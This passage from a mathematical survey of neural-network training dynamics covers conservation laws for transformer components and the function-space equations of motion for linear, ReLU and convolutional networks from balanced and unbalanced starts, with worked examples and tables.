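Most current language models use components that this work did not cover. Tran and colleagues treat several of them by a different method. For a given Q, the product of ∇Q with the derivatives of an output is a function of the input x, and Q is conserved only if this function is zero for all x. For the components they study, the function extends to complex inputs and is smooth there except at isolated poles, where it blows up. If Q is conserved, the extended function is also zero, so its poles must cancel, which gives equations for Q that do not contain x.

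GELU and SiLU, which is z/(1 + e^{−z}), are smooth functions that resemble the ReLU. Tran and colleagues prove that two dense layers with either function between them have no conserved quantities except constants. The model a·SiLU(bx), which has one hidden unit, shows why. At a = b = 1, the input 1 gives the push (0.731, 0.928) and the input −1 gives (−0.269, −0.072). These are not parallel, so they span both dimensions and leave 2 − 2 = 0 laws. With a ReLU, the same inputs give (1, 1) and (0, 0), and one law remains. That law comes from an exact scaling property of the ReLU that GELU and SiLU lack.

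SwiGLU layers, which are common in large language models, restore part of what GELU loses. Such a layer computes

A(SiLU(Bx) ⊙ Cx)

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each hidden unit has its own column of A and its own rows of B and C. The factor Cx is linear, so one can scale a row of C up and the matching column of A down. The laws are exactly the differences between the squared norms of these columns and rows. No law involves B, which sits inside the SiLU.

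For attention with several heads, Marcotte and colleagues found two conserved matrices per head but could not show that there were no other conserved quantities. Tran and colleagues show that there are none. When a head computes its scores from (XQ)(XK)ᵀ and its output from XVOᵀ, the complete set of conservation laws is QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OᵀO for each head, so heads have no laws in common.

Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so models add information about position. The original transformer added a fixed vector to each token, which only shifts the inputs and leaves the conserved quantities unchanged. Rotary encoding, now the more common choice, splits the columns of Q and K into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the distance between the two tokens. The scores then depend on QR_pKᵀ, with a different rotation R_p for each distance p. A matrix inserted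 between Q and K cancels only if it commutes with all these rotations, so within each pair of columns it can only scale and rotate. The rotations give no conserved quantity, as with the radial activations of the previous section. The scaling gives one per pair, the difference between the squared norms of that pair's columns in Q and in K. In a head of dimension 128, this reduces the number of conserved quantities for Q and K from 8,256 to 64, while V and O keep all of theirs.

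In a mixture of experts, a gate with weight matrix W scores the experts for each input and combines their outputs according to the scores. With SwiGLU experts and a softmax gate, each expert keeps its own conserved quantities, and the sum of the rows of W is also conserved. The same holds for sparse mixtures, which use only the k experts with the highest scores, provided k is greater than one. If k = 1 and the scores are normalised over the chosen experts, the chosen expert always has weight one, so the gate receives no gradient and every entry of W stays fixed.

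| Block | Complete list of laws | Number of laws |
|---|---|---|
| Two dense linear layers | Entries of the imbalance matrix | r(r + 1)/2 for r hidden units, fewer if r exceeds inputs plus outputs |
| Two dense layers with a ReLU | Difference of squared norms for each hidden unit | One per hidden unit |
| Two convolutional layers with a ReLU | The same, summed over the filters of each hidden channel | One per hidden channel |
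| Two dense layers with GELU or SiLU | None except constants | 0 |
| SwiGLU | ‖column of A‖² − ‖row of C‖² for each hidden unit | One per hidden unit |
| Attention head of dimension h | QᵀQ − KᵀK and VᵀV − OᵀO | h(h + 1) |
| The same head with rotary encoding | Difference of squared norms for each column pair of Q and K; VᵀV − OᵀO | h/2 + h(h + 1)/2 |
| Classification layer with softmax | Sum of the weights attached to each input | One per input |
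| Mixture of SwiGLU experts with a softmax gate | The laws of each expert; the sum of the rows of W | One per hidden unit of each expert, plus one per input |

Tran and colleagues also state the gating law for gates that normalise sigmoids, σ(w_i·x)/Σσ(w_p·x), instead of exponentials, but a direct check contradicts this. The sum of the rows is a linear function of the weights, so it stays constant for every data set only if adding the same vector to every row leaves the output unchanged. For two experts with gating weights 1 and 0 and input 1, the ratio of the gate values is σ(1)/σ(0) ≈ 1.46. Adding 1 to both weights changes the ratio to σ(2)/σ(1) ≈ 1.20, which changes the mixture. The laws of the individual experts still hold with such gates, because they do not depend on how the gate values are computed.

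### What completeness assumes

All these theorems concern laws that hold for every data set. Tran and colleagues grant that this requirement may look too restrictive, but defend it as a way to isolate the bias that comes from the architecture and the training method alone. The counting argument supports this defence. For one fixed data set, gradient flow has only one direction at each point, so Lie brackets add no new directions. Away from critical points, there are therefore D − 1 independent conserved quantities, whatever the architecture. These quantities in effect label the individual training paths, and usually nobody can write them down.

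The theorems also treat blocks in isolation, and a law could link several blocks. Marcotte and colleagues give an example with single-number inputs and two residual blocks. The first block turns x into y = x + u·ReLU(vx), and the second turns y into y + s·ReLU(ty). If u, v and t have the same sign, the network either returns x unchanged or multiplies it by (1 + uv)(1 + st). Every push is then parallel to the gradient of this one product, so there are 4 − 1 = 3 laws. The blocks account for two, u² − v² and s² − t². Integrating the equations gives the third, as long as s + t is not zero:

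log|u + v| + (u² + v²)/4 − log|s + t| − (s² + t²)/4

A search for polynomial laws would not find it. But the example seems exceptional, because their numerical count found no further law for two residual blocks with inputs of more than one dimension.

The theorems on attention and feedforward blocks do not cover normalisation layers, although nearly every transformer has them. Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation, which involves a square root, and the square root does not extend to all complex numbers in the way Tran and colleagues' method needs. Stacking attention layers causes a similar problem. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that the scaling symmetry of batch normalisation is exact only in an idealised version. Practical implementations add a small constant to the denominator, which breaks the symmetry slightly.

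The count for linear and ReLU layers also assumes that the derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs can point in any direction. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, violates this assumption because its derivatives always sum to zero. The 2025 paper handles this by treating the softmax as part of the network.

The theorems are about plain gradient flow. With weight decay at a constant rate c, the only laws are Q(e^{ct}θ), where Q(θ) is a law of plain gradient flow. This matches the exponential decay of the imbalance. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré report in *Keep the Momentum* that with momentum, the laws depend on time and are often fewer. For a simplified form of the Adam optimiser, which moves each parameter by the sign of its gradient, the 2025 paper found numerically that two-layer linear networks have no laws except in the model ab, where |a| − |b| replaces a²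 − b².

### Laws that hold only near one solution

A trained network can have symmetries that its architecture does not guarantee. Suppose two hidden ReLU neurons are active on every training example. They are linear on this data, so one can mix them slightly with an invertible matrix without changing any output. Gradient flow then conserves the off-diagonal entry of the imbalance matrix for this pair. The completeness theorem rules out this conservation as a general law, and here it lasts only until one of the neurons switches off on some example.

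In the more extreme case where a neuron is inactive on every example, it receives no gradient, so each of its weights is conserved. In a two-layer network this lasts for the rest of training, because the neuron's input is the training data, which doesn't change. In a deeper network, the earlier layers keep changing and may reactivate the neuron.

In their 2022 paper on flat minima, Zhao and colleagues construct a broader family of symmetries for nonlinear networks. These symmetries depend on the data and can transform a trained model into another that performs similarly on new samples.

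These extra laws don't contradict the completeness theorems, because a different data set would break each of them. Unlike the D − 1 labels that exist for any fixed data set, we can write them down. But stating them requires knowing which neurons are active, and that may change several times during training. The extra laws can describe the end of a run, after the pattern of active neurons has settled. Predicting the solution from the starting weights alone requires laws that hold throughout training, and the theorems list all such laws for the blocks in the table.

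## Writing the equation of motion of the function from a balanced start

Predictions depend on the function W, but gradient flow is an equation for the parameters. The chain rule turns it into an equation for W. Let J be the Jacobian of the end-to-end map, the matrix that holds the derivative of every entry of W with respect to every parameter. The loss gradient in parameter space is Jᵀ∇ℓ(W), so the parameters move with velocity −Jᵀ∇ℓ(W), and W moves with J times that velocity:

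dW/dt = −K(θ)∇ℓ(W), where K(θ) = J(θ)J(θ)ᵀ

K is the function-space kernel, which many papers call the finite-width neural tangent kernel. The equation still contains θ, and different settings of the layers can give the same W but a different K. We next use the conserved quantities to eliminate θ. If all settings that share W and the conserved values also share K, then K depends only on W and the starting weights, and we can track the function without tracking the layers. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, call such a motion intrinsic and study which architectures and starting weights produce it.

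### The product of two numbers

For z = ab, the Jacobian is (b, a) and K is the familiar speed factor a² + b². It equals √(λ² + 4z²), where λ is the imbalance, so

dz/dt = −√(λ² + 4z²) ℓ′(z)

Marcotte and colleagues use this equation as their simplest example. The start (2, 0.1) has λ = 3.99 and a multiplier of about 4.01 at z = 0.2. A balanced start has λ = 0 and a multiplier of 0.40 at the same z, about a tenth as large.

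The multipliers also change differently. As z grows from 0.2 to 1, the balanced one rises from 0.4 to 2, while the unbalanced one rises only from 4.01 to 4.46. Training from the unbalanced start therefore resembles that of a single weight at about four times the speed. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (2025) finds a similar effect for finite steps in shallow linear networks, deriving a convergence rate that falls as the imbalance gets smaller.

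With N balanced numbers instead of two, every factor has the absolute value |z|^{1/N}, and the multiplier is N|z|^{2−2/N}. The larger N is, the faster the multiplier vanishes as z approaches zero. At z = 0.001, it is 0.002 for two factors and 0.0003 for three.

### The balanced matrix equation

For dense linear layers, the product rule gives

dW/dt = −Σ_j A_jA_jᵀ ∇ℓ(W) B_jᵀB_j

where A_j = W_N···W_{j+1} is the product of the layers above layer j, B_j = W_{j−1}···W_1 is the product of those below, and an empty product is the identity. The task is to express A_jA_jᵀ and B_jᵀB_j through W.

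Balance makes this possible because balanced layers share their singular values, and their singular vectors line up. With square layers, one can therefore write W_j = U_jSV_jᵀ, with the same diagonal matrix S for every layer and V_{j+1} = U_j. In the product, each V_{j+1}ᵀU_j is the identity, so

W = U_N S^N V_1ᵀ

Each layer thus has the N-th roots of the singular values of W. If a three-layer network stretches some direction by 8, each layer stretches it by 2. The same cancellation gives A_jA_jᵀ = U_N S^{2(N−j)} U_Nᵀ, which is (WWᵀ)^{(N−j)/N}, and B_jᵀB_j = (WᵀW)^{(j−1)/N}. Substituting these yields the equation that Arora and colleagues published in 2018:

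dW/dt = −Σ_j (WWᵀ)^{(N−j)/N} ∇ℓ(W) (WᵀW)^{(j−1)/N}

This short proof for square layers follows Cohen and Razin. The original proof also covers layers of any width and repeated singular values, for which the singular vectors are not unique. It allows weight decay at rate c, which preserves exact balance and adds the term −cNW. The equation contains the depth but not the widths of the hidden layers.

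W and the imbalance do not determine the individual layers of a dense network. However, *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks* (Achour, Kohn and Rauhut, 2026) explains that two balanced factorisations of the same W differ only by orthogonal matrices inserted between the layers. These matrices cancel in products such as W_{j+1}W_{j+1}ᵀ, so all balanced factorisations of W give the same K. This generally fails for dense networks with nonzero imbalance, and deriving the equation then requires other methods.

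### Faster movement along directions already large in W

To see what the equation does to a gradient, split the gradient into pieces along the matrices u_rv_sᵀ, where u_r and v_s are left and right singular vectors of W. Arora and colleagues show that the equation multiplies each piece by

Σ_j σ_r^{2(N−j)/N} σ_s^{2(j−1)/N}

For two layers this is simply σ_r + σ_s. Suppose W has the singular values 1 and 0.01. The multipliers are then:

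| Layers | Along u₁v₁ᵀ | Along u₁v₂ᵀ | Along u₂v₂ᵀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.05 | 0.0065 |

Training thus changes W faster along directions in which W is already large, and this difference in speed grows with depth. As a result, deep linear networks tend towards low rank.

A network with a single output has a simpler equation. W is then a vector, and

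dW/dt = −‖W‖^{2−2/N} (∇ℓ + (N−1)P∇ℓ)

where P projects onto the direction of W. The length of W acts as a learning rate that grows during training, and the part of the gradient along W counts N times. Arora and colleagues compare the second effect to momentum, the technique of adding past steps to the current one, because a W that started near zero is roughly the sum of all the movement so far. The comparison depends on that start. The equation keeps no record of earlier gradients, and if W started far from zero, it would favour the direction of the starting point.

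### Can depth speed up training?

Arora and colleagues found that extra linear layers can accelerate training under losses other than squared error, such as the fourth power of the error. One would expect the layers to slow training, since all they do is make the loss non-convex. Saxe and colleagues had concluded in 2013 that depth slows training modestly under squared error.

Their illustration has two coefficients, w₁ and w₂, with targets of, say, 100 and 1. The loss is ¼(w₁ − 100)⁴ + ¼(w₂ − 1)⁴. When trained directly from near zero, w₁ diverges unless the step size is below 2/100² = 0.0002. At that step size, the error in w₂ shrinks by at most about 0.02% per step. In a two-layer network, the equation multiplies the gradient for w₂ by ‖W‖, which is about 100 once w₁ has nearly reached its target. Training can therefore start with steps small enough for w₁, and w₂ speeds up later.

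The larger multiplier applies to w₁ too, but does not destabilise it, because the gradient of a fourth power almost vanishes near the target. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) points out that squared error lacks this safeguard, so the argument does not carry over to it. For the fourth power, the 2018 paper derives a speed-up for w₂ of at least y₁/(4ε₁), where y₁ is the target of w₁ and ε₁ its starting size. If w₁ starts at 0.1, the speed-up is at least a factor of 250. The derivation assumes that the starting values have roughly the same ratio as the targets, which would rarely be true of a random start.

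Arora and colleagues tested the theory on a regression problem with 2,565 gas-sensor readings of 128 features each. They drew all initial weights from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 0.01, so the layers were only approximately balanced. A single-layer model that followed the derived equation closely reproduced the training curves of networks with two and three layers. Hidden layers of width 1 and width 100 gave similar curves, as the equation predicts.

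They then compared speeds, choosing the best step size for each model separately, because a shared step size could make a deeper network look faster just because it happened to suit that network. With squared error, the deeper networks were slightly slower than the single layer. With fourth-power error, they were much faster, and the three-layer network also beat the single layer trained with AdaGrad or AdaDelta, which adapt the step size explicitly. Adam, another adaptive method, was considerably faster than plain gradient descent on the deep network, though adding layers sped up Adam too.

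Adding more layers did not help from the same small start. A four-layer network made visible progress only after about 65,000 iterations, and an eight-layer network was still stuck after 100,000. The multiplier is close to zero when W is, which slows training more in deeper networks. Watanabe and colleagues calculate that, if the starting weights have scale s, the time W takes to escape from zero grows like log(1/s) for two layers and like s^{−(N−2)} for three or more. Dividing s by 10 multiplies this time by about 10 for three layers and by about a million for eight. Starting every layer near the identity matrix avoids the problem, and identity layers are balanced. With this start, the four- and eight-layer networks made progress immediately and trained faster than the single layer.

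The 2018 paper also reports one nonlinear test, on a small convolutional network for MNIST digits. Replacing each of the network's two dense weight matrices with a product of two matrices added about 15% to the parameter count and sped up training considerably at every setting tried. The authors still expected mixed results for nonlinear networks in general.

Watanabe and colleagues answered the question for squared error in 2026. They study linear regression in which the variance of the i-th input falls as i^{−a} and its target coefficient as i^{−b}. Depth improves the rate if b is below ½, because the length of W keeps growing as training fits more of the weak inputs, which keeps raising the multiplier. If b is above ½, the length of W levels off and depth leaves the rate unchanged.

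When a = 2 and all target coefficients are equal (b = 0), their scaling argument gives a loss that falls as t^{−1/2} for one layer, t^{−2/3} for two and t^{−3/4} for three. If the coefficients instead fall as 1/i, the loss falls as t^{−3/2} at any depth. Experiments with a task built from image data and with ReLU networks showed qualitatively the same pattern.

This result covers only the time after W has escaped from zero, so it leaves out the long initial wait of deep networks. In addition, t measures gradient-flow time rather than the number of gradient descent steps. A larger multiplier also makes the loss more sharply curved as a function of the weights, which forces gradient descent to take smaller steps, so the gain in the number of steps could be much smaller. This may be why the 2018 experiment, which tuned the step sizes, found no gain under squared error.

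### Steepest descent with a different metric

Arora and colleagues prove that, for a single output and more than two layers, adding a penalty to the loss of a single-layer model cannot produce the same effect. If the transformed gradient were the gradient of some function, its line integral around any closed loop would be zero. They construct a loop around the origin where the integral is nonzero, provided the original gradient is nonzero at W = 0.

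The argument assumes the ordinary distance between matrices. The direction of steepest descent depends on this choice, because it is the direction that lowers the loss most per unit of length. A Riemannian metric is a rule for measuring length that can vary from point to point. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (Bah, Rauhut and colleagues, 2019) gives a metric for which the balanced equation is exactly the steepest descent of the original loss ℓ. In this metric, the squared length of a small change Z at W is ⟨K⁻¹Z, Z⟩, the sum of the entrywise products of K⁻¹Z and Z, so a change along a direction with a large multiplier counts as short.

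For z = ab with a balanced start, K = 2|z|, so a small change dz has length |dz|/√(2|z|). Moving z from 0 to 0.01 covers a length of 0.141, about twenty times the 0.007 covered by the same change from 1 to 1.01.

These lengths are ordinary distances between weights. The balanced weights with product z > 0 are (√z, √z) and its negative, and the straight line from (0, 0) to (√z, √z) has length √(2z), which matches the metric. In larger networks, many balanced settings of the weights compute the same W, and the metric measures only the part of a weight change that is perpendicular to the set of those settings. This makes the map from balanced weights to W a Riemannian submersion. Chen (2025) uses this property in *Geodesics in the Deep Linear Network* to derive equations for the shortest paths between full-rank matrices.

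The definition of length uses K⁻¹, but K has no inverse on the whole matrix space if W has less than full rank, because the multiplier along u_rv_sᵀ is zero when σ_r and σ_s are both zero. Bah and colleagues show that the remaining directions are exactly those that preserve the rank of W to first order. They therefore define the metric separately on the set of matrices of each rank k.

They also prove that under squared error, a balanced flow keeps the rank of W constant at all finite times. If W starts with rank 3, it keeps rank 3, even if some of its singular values become extremely small. In the limit of infinite time, the rank can drop but can't rise.

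For example, suppose the product z = ab starts from (a, b) = (1, −1) with target 1, so that z = −1 and λ = 0. The solution is z(t) = −1/(2e^{2t} − 1), which approaches zero from below. The loss would keep falling if z became positive, but z never crosses zero because the multiplier 2|z| shrinks to zero as z approaches it.

### Where the flow ends

Bah and colleagues prove that under squared error, the layers converge to a critical point from any start, balanced or not. The loss never increases, which keeps W bounded. The main step is to show that the conserved imbalances then keep every layer bounded too. Łojasiewicz proved that a bounded gradient flow of an analytic function (one that equals its Taylor series near each point) converges to a single critical point.

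The proof requires the training inputs to span the whole input space. This means that there are at least as many examples as input dimensions, and that only one unrestricted linear map minimises the loss. The theorem therefore concerns whether training reaches the best fit, rather than which of many exact fits it reaches. The balanced equation holds without this condition.

A critical point could still be a poor solution. At a strict saddle point, the loss curves downwards in at least one direction, and gradient flow avoids such points from almost all starts (all except a set of zero volume). Bah and colleagues use this to show that, for almost all starts, the limit W is the best matrix of its rank k. For two layers, they also prove that k is as large as the architecture and data allow, so training reaches a global minimum.

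For three or more layers, the theorem does not determine which rank training reaches. It would still hold if training reached the best rank-one matrix, even if the network could represent a better matrix of rank five. The difficulty comes from saddle points that are not strict, and the simplest one is at zero. With target 1, the loss of the model ab is about ½ − ab near zero, which curves downwards along a = b. For abc it is about ½ − abc, which has no second-order term, so the theorem about strict saddles does not apply. *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* (2021) shows that every linear network with at least three layers has non-strict saddles.

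Bah and colleagues conjectured that training reaches the largest possible rank from almost all starts at any depth. Their simulations with up to 20 layers, on the task of reproducing the input through a narrow layer, agreed with this. Several later papers have proved parts of it or extended the theorem:

- *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) carries the theorem over to finite steps, with the same gap for three or more layers.
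- *Global Convergence Analysis of Deep Linear Networks with A One-neuron Layer* (2022) proves convergence to a global minimum from almost all starts in a certain set, for networks in which some layer has a single neuron.
- *The loss landscape of deep linear neural networks* reinterprets an earlier proof to show that sufficiently wide networks with a standard random start (Xavier initialisation) meet no non-strict saddles, with high probability.

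In 2026, Achour and colleagues still described the general question as open.

Exactly balanced starts need a separate theorem because they have zero volume among all starts, so a result for "almost all" starts may not cover them. Bah and colleagues prove that, for almost every balanced start of rank k, W converges either to the best matrix of rank k or to a critical point of lower rank. They conjecture that the second outcome has zero volume among balanced starts if k is no larger than the rank of the best fit. As stated, the conjecture fails in the smallest case, the balanced model ab with target 1. There, every start with negative z converges to zero, and these are half of the rank-one starts. The conjecture also fails for square matrices of full rank, because their determinant cannot change sign without passing through zero, so a balanced start whose determinant has the wrong sign cannot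 reach the best fit.

In the model ab, a small imbalance λ removes this barrier, because the multiplier at z = 0 is then |λ| instead of zero. Rounding errors alone can create such an imbalance, and Bah and colleagues warn that simulations may not show convergence to zero for long.

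## Writing the equation of motion when the start is not balanced

Random starting weights are almost never exactly balanced, so the balanced matrix equation describes their training only approximately. An exact equation is possible if the end-to-end map W and the starting imbalance together determine the function-space kernel K, as they do for the product ab. In larger networks, whether W and the imbalance determine K depends on the architecture.

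In their paper on intrinsic training dynamics, Marcotte and colleagues define three properties that a starting point θ₀ can have, from strongest to weakest:

1. Recoverability: near θ₀, W and the conserved quantities determine all the parameters.
2. Intrinsic metric: among the settings near θ₀ that share its conserved values, W determines K.
3. Intrinsic dynamics: W determines K along every path that gradient flow can take from θ₀, whatever the loss.

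Each property implies the next, because the parameters determine K and gradient flow does not change the conserved values. Balanced dense networks have the second property but generally not the first, because rotations between the layers change the weights but not K.

To test the first two properties, one looks for small changes to the parameters that preserve both W and the conserved quantities to first order. If there are none, the parameters are recoverable. Otherwise, the metric is intrinsic only if K stays the same along all of these changes.

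### A number times a vector

The simplest example beyond ab is the model uvx, where u is a number and v is a vector with m entries. The end-to-end map is z = uv, and the Jacobian gives

K = vvᵀ + u²I

The conserved quantity is λ = u² − ‖v‖². Since ‖z‖² = u²‖v‖², it follows that u⁴ − λu² − ‖z‖² = 0, which has one positive solution for u²:

u² = (λ + √(λ² + 4‖z‖²))/2

Also vvᵀ = zzᵀ/u², so z and λ determine K. K multiplies the part of the loss gradient perpendicular to z by u², and the part along z by u² + ‖v‖² = √(λ² + 4‖z‖²).

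If λ is large and positive, both multipliers are close to λ, and z moves like the weights in plain regression. If λ is large and negative, the perpendicular multiplier is close to zero, so the length of z changes but its direction hardly does. The table shows the effect on the data set x = (1, 2), y = 1, for three starts that all give z = (0.1, 0).

| Start | λ | Multiplier across z | Multiplier along z | Final z |
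|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = 10, v = (0.01, 0) | 100 | 100 | 100 | (0.28, 0.36) |
| u = 0.316, v = (0.316, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | (0.38, 0.31) |
| u = 0.01, v = (10, 0) | −100 | 0.0001 | 100 | (1.00, 0.00) |

The first run ends at the exact fit closest to the start, while the third only stretches z.

The derivation divides by u, so u must be nonzero. If λ is negative, u can pass through zero during training. When it does, z is zero for any direction of v, but K = vvᵀ still depends on that direction.

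### Dense linear layers

With more hidden units, W and the imbalance can leave K open. Achour and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs. Both of these networks compute the identity:

- W₂ = diag(1, 2) and W₁ = diag(1, ½)
- W₂ with rows (0, 2) and (1, 0), and W₁ with rows (0, 1) and (½, 0)

Both networks have the imbalance matrix diag(0, 15/4). In each, the first hidden unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the second has an incoming weight of ½ and an outgoing weight of 2. But the second unit carries the second input entry in the first network and the first input entry in the other, so the top-left entry of W has the multiplier 2 in the first network and 4.25 in the other. The imbalance matrix describes the hidden units but does not show which part of W each one carries.

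The two cases are also connected. For any rotation O, the layers O·diag(1, 2) and diag(1, ½)·Oᵀ compute the identity with the same imbalance, and a quarter turn exchanges the two multipliers. The rotation would make no difference if both hidden units had the same imbalance. Marcotte and colleagues call a start relaxed balanced if there are numbers λ_j such that

W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ = λ_j I

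for every pair of adjacent layers. Ordinary balance is the case where every λ_j is zero.

They prove that relaxed balance gives an intrinsic metric for two layers of full rank whose hidden layer is no wider than the input or the output. If σ_r and σ_s are nonzero singular values of W, the multiplier along u_rv_sᵀ is

½√(λ² + 4σ_r²) + ½√(λ² + 4σ_s²)

For λ = 0 this is σ_r + σ_s, as before. In the earlier example with singular values 1 and 0.01, the balanced multipliers were 2, 1.01 and 0.02. With λ = 4 they become 4.47, 4.24 and 4.00, so the preference for directions already large in W almost disappears.

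For many networks, no equation in W alone describes the motion for every loss if the imbalance matrix is not a multiple of the identity. Marcotte and colleagues prove this for networks whose layers both have full rank and whose hidden layer is no wider than the larger of the input and the output. They first find a small change to the weights, like the rotation above, that alters K but preserves W and the imbalance. They then use the Chow–Rashevskii theorem about Lie brackets to show that training can reach every nearby setting of the weights with the same conserved values if the loss function may change along the way. Training can therefore return to the same W with a different K.

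With two or more hidden units, a random start has zero probability of being relaxed balanced, so the exact equation covers only specially prepared starts. Wider hidden layers are still an open case, with one exception. If the network has a single input and a single output, W is a number z, and

K = √(2 tr(S²) − (tr S)² + 4z²)

where S is the imbalance matrix. This holds for any start and any number of hidden units.

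The same results apply to the query-key and value-output matrix products in an attention head. A head usually has a smaller dimension than the token vectors, so the negative result applies, and the two products generally have no equation of motion of their own.

Relaxed balance also works for deeper networks with square layers. The singular vectors of adjacent layers still line up, but each layer's squared singular values now exceed those of the layer below by λ_j. With λ₁ = 3 and λ₂ = 5, for example, a singular value of 6 in W comes from singular values of 1, 2 and 3 in the three layers. Finding these from W means solving a polynomial equation whose degree is the number of layers. For infinitely many layers, each close to the identity, Marcotte and colleagues obtain an explicit formula instead. With zero imbalance it is the balanced equation with an integral in place of the sum:

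dW/dt = −∫₀¹ (WWᵀ)^{1−s} ∇ℓ(W) (WᵀW)^s ds

### Path products in ReLU networks

In a ReLU network, which has no end-to-end matrix, one can follow the path products instead. A path runs from an input to an output through one neuron in each hidden layer, and its path product is the product of the weights along it. Each output is the sum of the path products over all paths that lead to it through active neurons, each multiplied by the input entry where the path begins. Until some neuron switches on or off for a training example, the loss therefore depends on the weights only through the path products.

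Marcotte and colleagues prove that, near any starting point with no zero weights, the path products and the conserved quantities together determine the weights. Each hidden neuron's conservation law fixes its scale, which the path products leave undetermined. The theorem holds for networks of any depth, including those with skip connections, linear neurons and max-pooling.

Two path products can be written as ca and cb, where c is the product of the weights they share. The Lie bracket of their gradients is a combination of those gradients, so brackets add no new directions. The proof therefore also shows that the per-neuron laws are the complete list for fully connected ReLU networks of any depth with at least two neurons in each layer. The 2023 paper had confirmed this only numerically for more than two layers.

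Path products hardly simplify the problem. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 79,400 weights, not counting biases, and its 784,000 path products vary in 79,300 dimensions. The end-to-end matrix of a linear network of the same shape has only 7,840 entries.

The function itself cannot replace the path products either. With a ReLU between their layers, the two networks that computed the identity both compute the ReLU of each input entry, and their per-neuron laws still have equal values. Achour and colleagues use this pair to show that the function and the conserved quantities do not determine K in dense ReLU networks. The path products of the two networks differ because they depend on which neuron carries which entry.

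### Convolutions with stride one

Much less is undetermined in a linear convolutional network with one filter per layer. For a filter A of length three followed by a filter B of length two, with stride one, the kernel is a sum K_A + K_B, where K_A contains only products of two entries of A and K_B contains only products of two entries of B.

Suppose we know the end-to-end filter and have found one way to factor it into A and B. If the network uses this factorisation, its actual filters are γA and B/γ for some unknown γ, and

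K = γ²K_A + K_B/γ²

The conserved difference δ = ‖γA‖² − ‖B/γ‖² then fixes the scale through a quadratic equation like the one for uvx:

γ² = (δ + √(δ² + 4‖A‖²‖B‖²)) / (2‖A‖²)

For A = (0, 1, 0), B = (1, 1) and δ = 1, this gives γ² = 2.

There may be several factorisations to choose from, however. Achour and colleagues point out that the end-to-end filter (0, 1, 1, 0) has three:

- (0, 1, 0) followed by (1, 1)
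- (1, 1, 0) followed by (0, 1)
- (0, 1, 1) followed by (1, 0)

K still differs between the three pairs after each is rescaled to zero imbalance. For example, the multiplier of the first end-to-end entry is 0.71 for the first two pairs and 1.41 for the third. So with stride one, the end-to-end filter and the imbalance do not determine K in general.

This failure is milder than in dense networks, because there are only finitely many separate factorisations and training moves the filters continuously. If the starting filters have no common polynomial factor, they are recoverable in the sense of Marcotte and colleagues, and they determine which factorisation applies. The equation can fail to identify the right factorisation only when two filters come to share a factor, because they can then exchange roots without changing the end-to-end filter.

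### Larger strides and images

Strides above one usually remove the choice. In the earlier example, a filter (a, b, c) with stride two followed by (d, e) gave the end-to-end filter (ad, bd, cd + ae, be, ce). If the second and fourth entries, bd and be, are both nonzero, they determine (d, e) up to scale, and the first and last entries then determine a and c. As polynomials, the layers are a + bx + cx² and d + ex². The second contains only even powers of x, so we generally cannot swap factors between the two layers.

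Achour and colleagues prove this for any number of layers on one-dimensional signals, provided every stride except possibly the last exceeds one. For all end-to-end filters outside an exceptional set, exactly 2^{N−1} settings of the layers produce a given filter with given values of the N − 1 imbalances. These settings differ only in sign and have the same K, so the function follows a Riemannian gradient flow whether or not the start is balanced.

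The exceptional set includes the filters with b = 0 in the example, where both layers contain only even powers and can be swapped. The layers (1, 0, 2) and (2, 1) are balanced and give the end-to-end filter (2, 0, 5, 0, 2). The layers (2, 0, 1) and (1, 2) are also balanced and give the same filter, but the multiplier for its second entry is 4 for one pair and 1 for the other.

Training rarely ends at such a filter. Diederen, Rauhut and Terstiege (2026) prove in *Convergence of gradient flow for learning convolutional neural networks* that gradient flow converges to a critical point under squared error. Achour and colleagues add that, with these strides and enough data, the limiting filter is nonzero and lies outside the exceptional set for almost all data and starts. The imbalances help to exclude zero. If both filters vanished, their norms would be equal, which a typical start rules out.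 A critical point where only one filter vanishes is a strict saddle.

For signals with two or more dimensions, such as images, Achour and colleagues state the same result for all strides, including one. They assume that each filter is longer than one entry in at least two directions, as 3 × 3 filters are. The result holds because a typical filter's polynomial in two variables does not factor, so the end-to-end polynomial usually has only one factorisation into layers, apart from scale and order. In one variable, by contrast, a real polynomial always splits into factors of degree one or two, which different layers can exchange.

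Their theorem does not fully account for the order of the layers. Two layers can be swapped if their filters have the same size and all strides between them are one. Their proof correctly notes that the swap leaves K unchanged, but the swap also exchanges the two norms, and restoring the original imbalance requires rescaling the filters, which changes K. For example, suppose one network has a 2 × 2 filter with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) in its first layer and one with rows (0, 2) and (2, 0) in its second. Another network has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) in its first layer and (2, 0) and (0, 2) in its second. Both compute the same end-to-end filter, and in both the squared norms are 2 and 8. But the multiplier for the top-left entry of the end-to-end filter is 1 in the first network and 4 in the second.

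The theorem therefore holds as stated if no two layers are interchangeable, or if interchangeable layers have equal norms. Otherwise, we also need to know which factor belongs to which layer. We can normally work this out from the initial filters, because the filters change continuously.

Dense layers are different because fixing the imbalance still leaves a continuous range of possible factorisations. The same is true of linear convolutional networks with several channels per layer, which these theorems do not cover.

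Some nonlinear convolutional networks also have nearly unique filters. Achour and colleagues extend their argument to two layers with a ReLU between them, again with one filter per layer. *On the Geometry and Optimization of Polynomial Convolutional Networks* proves that when the activation is a power such as z², the function determines the filters almost everywhere, up to rescaling.

### When the motion is a mirror flow

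We cannot immediately read from an equation for the function which of many exact fits training reaches. The argument for plain regression relied on the total movement staying in the span of the training inputs. When K changes during training, each gradient is multiplied by a different matrix, so the total movement can leave that span.

A mirror flow gets around this problem. For a linear model with coefficients w, it has the form

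d/dt ∇R(w) = −∇ℓ(w)

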